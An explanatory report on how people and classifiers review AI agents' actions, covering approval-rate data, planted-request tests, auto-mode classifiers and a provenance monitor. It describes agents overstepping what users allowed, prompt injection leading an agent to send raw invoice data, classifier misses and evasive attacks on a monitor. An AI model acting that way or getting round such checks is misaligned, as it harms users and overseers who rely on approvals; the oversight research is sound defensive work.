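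Claude Code's 93% approval rate could therefore come from careful users whose agent gets 7% of its requests wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in the later post that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. Many may do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became less careful, because Anthropic doesn't say which users and months each figure covers, and newer models may make fewer bad requests.

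Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. However, they often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% isn't evidence that they would catch a dangerous command.

The approval rate also excludes every action that users have let Claude Code take without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

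### Planted requests

To measure the supervisor's attention, the shop needs requests whose right answer it already knows. It can write bad requests itself, such as a refund for more than the customer paid, and add them to her queue. If she refuses 24 out of 30 and approves the other 6, her unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests she approves, is 20%.

Thirty requests leave plenty of room for luck. The Wilson score interval is a standard margin of error for a proportion:

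( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of planted requests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 out of 30, the interval is about 63% to 90%, so she might be missing anywhere from one in ten bad refunds to more than one in three. If she caught 240 out of 300, the interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

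The program must recognize a planted refund and stop before the payment even if she approves it. The planted refunds should also resemble the bad ones the shop gets, because she would catch obvious fakes more easily. The test slightly changes what it measures. Adding 30 bad refunds to 1,000 ordinary requests raises the share of bad ones from 2% to about 5%, which may make her more alert. It also gives her more to read, which matters if reviewers tire as Turan assumes.

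Planted requests are still worth using because reviewers' carelessness may otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers can stop overseeing the work effectively long before they miss any particular failure.

Anthropic has reported a large test of this kind. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%.

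The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate was below the 20% floor in Turan's model. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who click fastest are likely to reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

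The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. Participants in Yan's experiment caught about 60%, more than four times the testers' share, so the shop can't look up a single human catch rate.

The difference determines whether a review is worth its cost. At 60%, the supervisor's $3 review of a $480 refund prevented $14.40 of expected loss. At 13.6%, it would prevent $3.26, and reviewing any refund below about $441 would cost more than it saved.

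### Handing the decision to a model

Claude Code's auto mode, which has a model review actions in the user's place, sorts them into three groups:

1. Tools that only read, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that match the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can look at them later in the version history.
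3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier first gives a quick answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the tools' results because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions.

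In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user never named that job. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the run stops and a person has to decide. If a script started the run with nobody to ask, the process ends.

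Anthropic tested the classifier's quick answer alone and then with the second look:

| Test | Error counted | Quick answer only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

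The second look removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone noticed it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest kind for a classifier to recognize.

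An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did. It examined 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't, so its miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Many of the misses were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Developers can undo an edit to a project file, but another program may act on it first.

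Anthropic published new comparisons in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has changed the setting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The strongest of the new comparisons reused the 1,053 commands from the tester study. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode would have allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. The testers had little at stake, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large lead for auto mode. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, where the danger depended on what the user had meant.

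Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, no prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent) succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% had succeeded without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

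Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running, so the tester study should be replicated by outside researchers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Approval rates will be harder to compare from now on because people in auto mode no longer see most of the routine requests that made up the 93% and the 97%.

### What experienced users do

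In *Auto mode is now the default*, Anthropic treats frequent approval mainly as a sign of inattention. Its earlier study of usage records, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favorable account. The study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the same data, so it doesn't add independent support.

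Anthropic itself offers other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users would have started that way even if they disliked it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Another explanation is that the most experienced users are unusual. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while many cautious users may never have reached 750 sessions.

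More interruptions don't necessarily mean more protection either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common causes Anthropic lists. An interruption can also come too late, as Yue found with her inbox.

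Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments, since it can ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones.

The same study gives a reason to expect high approval rates even from attentive people. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, based on limited context. A reversible action can still be wrong, but most of what agents do seems to give a reviewer little cause for alarm.

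### Reviewers of agents' code

GitHub's public records let outsiders study approvals without relying on a vendor. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that someone normally reviews before adding it. *Habituation at the Gate* covers 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents.

The researchers split each person's reviews at the midpoint and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half to 36.8% in the second. These rates are far below Claude Code's 93%, partly because a GitHub reviewer can also leave comments without approving or requesting changes. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

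The rise was 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 12.3. For Devin it was 3.8 points, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 8.3, so there may have been no rise. Codex and Cursor had too few repeat reviewers for a useful estimate.

The paper also reports a larger rise of 14.5 points between the first and last tenth of reviews when ranked by the reviewer's experience. This figure is harder to interpret. If the researchers ranked all reviews by how many the person had already done, as their description suggests, the last tenth would come mostly from the people who did the most reviews, and they may have been more lenient from the start.

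Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and those comments were shorter. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

The researchers consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust, they may have had too much work and approved doubtful cases, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit (habituation). The researchers favor habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

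More approvals and fewer comments are weaker evidence of careless review than they appear, because better code would also produce them. Reviewers write comments largely to point out problems, so someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write.

The study's controls rule out some explanations. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. When the researchers modeled each reviewer's approvals, the reviewer's experience predicted them better than the date did. But the two are hard to separate, because experience grows over time and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

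None of these controls measures the quality of the agents' code. All four agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers who also assigned the agents' tasks may have learned which tasks the agents handled well. Telling habituation from justified trust would require counting the defects later found in approved changes. If approvals rose but defects per approved change didn't, the trust was probably justified. The mammogram readers described earlier, for example, sped up without missing more cancers.

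### What developers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved agents' actions without close review.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%). The difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

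The 61% includes anyone who was lax about at least one of seven types of action. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of respondents were often lax. The share was highest for using the internet or connected tools, where a quick approval may be reasonable. The 21% who were often lax about reading passwords and other sensitive files are more worrying, because one careless approval could expose a company's systems.

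Among the 147 developers who were aware of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey can't show which came first, because a developer whose careless approval led to an incident would now count as aware of one.

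People who gave agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new text of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This might also help explain why Claude Code users reject many plans but few commands.

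Most respondents (83%) said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produced. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand (a weak correlation of 0.22).

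The researchers recruited volunteers mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States and 79% used Claude Code, so the survey's percentages don't describe developers in general. The researchers also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, including 251 from LinkedIn and similar channels because the person had finished in under 13 minutes. Many of these were probably careless or fraudulent, but excluding them may also have removed some people who hurry through approval prompts.

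### Why people approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the interviews, decisions depended mainly on five considerations, which the survey respondents also recognized:

| Consideration | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Scope | 81% are more likely to approve access with clear limits |
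| Risk | 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges |
| Fit with the task | 67% are less likely to approve a request that doesn't match the task |
| Familiarity | 57% are more likely to approve if they trust the tool or vendor |
| Environment | 82% are more likely to approve in an isolated or controlled environment |

Sixty-two percent of respondents said they would never let an agent use sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights. People with fixed limits like these would do better to put them in a deny rule, so that they can't approve such a request when they're tired.

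Of the survey respondents, 48% said they read approval requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee paid attention at first but stopped caring after the agent repeatedly asked for similar permissions. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything.

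Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Suppose the shop's supervisor approves 40 refunds in the last ten minutes of her shift without examining them, because she wants to go home. A system that learns from past decisions might infer that she wants similar refunds paid automatically and stop asking her about them. The shop should ask her to set any rule for automatic refunds separately, when she has time to think about what it would allow.

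A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for "not this action" and "not this whole approach".

This study has sampling limits too. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and the survey reached people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. People with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to reply.

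### Where the records and the answers agree

Usage records and surveys both suggest that people check individual actions less as they get used to an agent. Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience, and a third of Salerno's respondents say they have become less careful. Many people also watch the agent while it works. In Salerno's survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary, and Anthropic's records also show interruptions.

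They also report similar reasons why people step in. Wu's respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's list of causes is also mostly corrections and delays. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated groups, because most of Wu's respondents and most of Salerno's interviewees also used Claude Code.

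Nearly half of Salerno's respondents say they read requests carefully, yet fewer than 14% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. They were different people in different situations, so this doesn't prove that the respondents exaggerated. But on another question in Salerno's survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. The 22-point gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that people's descriptions of their own care depend heavily on the wording.

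Neither the usage records nor the surveys show how many approved requests people should have refused. The records include each click but not whether it was correct, and survey respondents may not know which of their approvals were mistakes. Even reading a request carefully may not reveal that it should be refused, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out.

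The shop can later learn the right answer for some requests. When a refund turns out to be wrong, the shop can look up who approved it, what the request showed and how long the request was open on the screen. This would link approvals to losses, but only for mistakes that somebody notices.

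## Experiments on what reviewers catch

Planted bad requests can measure one supervisor's attention, and they can also be used to compare screen designs. If researchers show different people the same bad requests on different screen designs and count the approvals, they could learn what an approval request should include.

### A request that looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* starts with a case that nobody could judge from the request alone. An agent is checking a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions that lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

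The user lets the agent send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer who checks all three will approve, and the auditor will get the raw rows. Tying the approval to the exact file wouldn't help, because she approved that file.

The same thing can happen with a refund. Suppose the shop refunds only broken items, and the customer's photo shows one broken $40 cup from a set of 12. If the agent copies the order total into the refund, the supervisor sees a request for $480 on order 7731, and both the amount and the order number match the order.

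The researchers call this a cumulative violation because it depends on earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### Four screens for the same decision

The researchers compared four screens, each with 20 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each of the 80 people approved or denied 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instruction. The requests came from simulated work with email, shared documents and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. The screens showed:

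- a short description of the action
- the description with the tool's exact arguments
- the arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order
- a linked summary, with the same facts as the log in a different arrangement

For the invoices, the linked summary quotes the user's instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps the statement is based on. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so she has to compare it with the instruction herself.

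| Screen | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

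The last step, from the log to the summary, matters most for the researchers' idea because the two contain the same facts and differ only in how they present them. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the summary lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the summary may have made no difference. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

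The drop of 22.5 points between the short description and the full log is more convincing, because a clear improvement would remain even with a margin of about 12 points either way, like the one for the last step. Either of the two steps in this drop, at about 11 points each, could be chance on its own. So the experiment supports showing the arguments, the instruction and the history together, but it doesn't establish how much each contributes.

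People also answered 5.4 seconds faster with the summary than with the log (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0). That difference can matter to a busy supervisor. If her average times equalled these medians and 85 requests arrived an hour, the queue formula from earlier would give a mean time to an answer of about 7 minutes with the log and under 3 minutes with the summary. Participants scored 81.7% on comprehension with the summary and 76.7% with the log, though that difference could be chance too. They rated both screens as much more demanding than the short description.

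When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen, so there was no improvement. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain, though the numbers are small.

### The summary needs a reliable monitor

The participants saw correct statements about where each file came from. In ordinary use, a program has to work this out, so the researchers built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which data each file came from. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

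In a separate test with 120 prepared violations, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The number of cumulative violations it detected fell from 69 to 60 under a set of evasive attacks, and to 51 when the records had gaps.

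Even the 89.2% rate could erase the summary's advantage over the log. Participants refused 75.8% of bad requests when every statement was correct. If the monitor had supplied the right statement for only 89.2% of bad requests, and participants had refused 75.8% of those but approved all the others, they would have refused 67.6% overall, almost the same as the 67.5% refused with the log. Assuming they would approve all the others is pessimistic because a reviewer can still read the recorded steps, although a statement that leaves out the problem might reassure her. The researchers haven't yet tested people with wrong and incomplete summaries, but they recommend doing so.

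The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. The researchers ran two small language models on tasks that contained attacks, with 120 runs each. Without the monitor, the agents carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 runs. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, those counts fell to 6 and 7. The agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks out of 120, dropping from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

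It is therefore better for software to block the violations it can recognize than to rely on the supervisor to refuse them. The researchers suggest sending her the "unknown" cases instead, with a note about what is missing. Blocking all of those could stop a lot of legitimate work. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7% when records were incomplete.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

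A person could also make approval decisions before the agent starts, when she isn't in a hurry. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, airport travel and trip planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

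Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight necessary ones run and passing the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

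| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Mean time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but blocked less overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules took 13 seconds less than approval of each action, which could be chance, though they might save more time over a longer period because people set them only once. Most necessary actions went ahead under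 all three designs.

The rules blocked little because most of them only prompted participants for a decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions, and the "ask" rules turned another 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

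The clearest missed opportunity was the rule for private information. Choosing "never" would have stopped both attempts to read private data without blocking anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and someone who might later want help with a budget has a reason to choose "ask".

### Why the approvals don't prove carelessness

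Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the prompts for overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for participants who decided on each action individually. The experiment can't establish that setting rules made people careless, although the difference suggests it.

The participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Someone who strongly objected to the agent reading her messages could choose "never", and the agent would then not ask her about them, so the people who still got that prompt were probably more willing to say yes. But this explains only part of the gap. Even if participants had refused all 46 overreach actions that ran or stopped without a prompt, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

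The designs also differed in other ways, including the number of prompts and the instructions. Choosing "ask" may have made a later prompt look like something participants had already half agreed to, or setting four rules may have made them feel they had dealt with the risky cases. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Yan first assigned people at random to the three designs but later recruited more for standing rules alone, who make up 19 of the 35. The later recruitment probably didn't cause the main result, because the 16 people from the random stage showed a similar gap of 25.0 points in blocked overreach (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2).

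Approving overreach isn't necessarily careless. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and participants may have wanted some of the extras. For example, the assistant's offer to call the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 said yes to the call, as did all 31 people whose rules led to that prompt. Many of them may have read the prompt and thought the call was a good idea.

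Participants with standing rules took about 9 seconds per prompt, and those who approved each action took 8 seconds, so there is no sign that standing rules led to faster clicking. The two groups answered different mixes of prompts, so the times don't show that they were equally careful.

Results from the automated review group suggest that reducing routine prompts may not be enough to make people strict. Seven of the ten prompts in that group were about overreach, yet participants approved 46% of them, even though they had learned at the start that the assistant would ask when it was unsure.

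### Faster review with false confidence

Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, including those whose rules blocked the least. In other experiments, too, how well people thought they had checked an agent's work did not match how many errors they found.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the trace of a Microsoft web-browsing agent. A trace is the record of an agent's steps, with explanations and screenshots. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red X meant something contradicted it.

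The researchers tested the redesign on 12 employees of a large technology company. Each person judged whether the agent had correctly answered eight questions, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Mean time when the person caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
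| Mean confidence when the person missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new trace made participants faster but did not help them find more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the two extra correct judgments were on answers that were right. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new trace.

These results are rough because each version had only 11 missed errors. Confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 1.88). Time fell by 0.65 standard deviations, with an interval from a decrease of 1.54 to an increase of 0.12.

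Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. They prepared the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the trace wrongly recorded it as complete.

Showing the agent's steps can mislead people as well. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable. But each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

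Programmers who reviewed an agent's code were overconfident too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six small Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two. In the other two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants made 71 attempts with usable results at the hidden-defect tasks, and they fixed the defect in 28. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they left it in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

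Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Because repairs take time, the difference doesn't show how much longer they spent looking for the defect. It does suggest that a very short review is a better warning sign than low confidence, which was rare even among reviewers who were wrong.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall results were about the same before and after a visible failure, so this needs a larger test.

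The effects of feedback might last longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and they then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice could also explain the rise. Still, if the shop plants bad refunds in the supervisor's queue, it can easily tell her afterwards which ones she missed.

### How far the results carry over

Bad requests were far more common in these experiments than they would be at work. They made up half of the requests in the linked-summary experiment and 39% of the actions in Yan's study, compared with 2% in the shop's example. Reviewers who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the one dangerous command they saw. Rarity may not be the main reason, because the people, commands and screens also differed from those in the other experiments. Even so, the shop shouldn't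 plan on a supervisor catching 60% or 76% of bad refunds.

Whether a stricter screen saves money also depends on how rare bad requests are. In the linked-summary experiment, participants refused 10 of 120 legitimate requests with the short description and 17 of 120 with the summary. Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 of the shop's $480 refunds, 20 of them bad. With the summary, the supervisor would stop about six more bad refunds than with the short description, saving about $2,960, but would also refuse about 57 more good ones, costing about $3,430 at the earlier figure of $60 each. If 50 refunds were bad, the summary would save about $7,400 and cost about $3,330. The difference in good requests refused is small enough to be chance, so the shop should measure its own rate before relying on either estimate.

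The sessions were also short. The volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and Yan's participants took about 11 minutes in total. People who read a screen carefully for 12 requests may only glance at it by the hundredth. That could change how the screens compare, because a long summary helps only those who read it.

Nobody in these experiments could lose their own money, files or job. Yan's participants received $10 for taking part, and the volunteers who used the linked summary received nothing. A supervisor who has to explain a $4,000 mistake might check more carefully. She would also know the shop's refund policy, whereas the participants were judging tasks somebody else had invented. Experience made a difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people,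 respectively.

Some of these differences raise the catch rate in experiments and others lower it, so no simple correction would turn an experimental catch rate into one for the shop. Comparisons within one experiment are safer to use because each group reviewed the same kinds of requests with nothing at stake.

### What an approval request should show

For the refund that includes 11 unbroken cups, a request based on these findings might look like this:

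In one example, an agent is told to "Refund only the items that arrived broken" and asks for approval to refund $480 to card_52 for order 7731. The refund would pay for all 12 cups, but the customer's photo shows only one broken cup. The request states the agent's assumption that the other 11 are broken too, and discloses that it has not checked whether the customer has had a replacement. The reviewer can open the photo and the order record from the request.

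              Approve      Change      Refuse
```

Participants approved far fewer bad requests when they had the instruction, the exact action and the history behind it, so these three items have the best support. In this request, the supervisor can open the history through the evidence line.

Adding a line that states a request's effect is reasonable if the team can produce it reliably. Participants decided faster with such a line than with a full log, and the best estimate is that they also approved fewer bad requests. If the program can't determine the effect, it should display a note that the effect is unknown and show the log.

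The evidence for the last two lines is weaker. Participants in the trace studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but the final experiment found no increase in errors caught. The "not checked" line is there so that the supervisor doesn't mistake a missing fact for a reassuring one, but no experiment has tested it separately. The request has no green check marks for the same reason, although their effect is also untested.

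The linked summary took twice as long to read as the short description, so the shop should use it only for refunds large enough to justify a careful review. Smaller refunds could go through without a prompt, under a cap in the refund tool.

If the shop offers standing rules, the settings page should explain that "ask" doesn't block anything. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions each rule would send back to them, with an estimate of how often that would happen. This hasn't been tested either, but it would help the supervisor notice when she already knows her answer. For example, she could then choose "never" for refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order, instead of having to spot each one in her queue.
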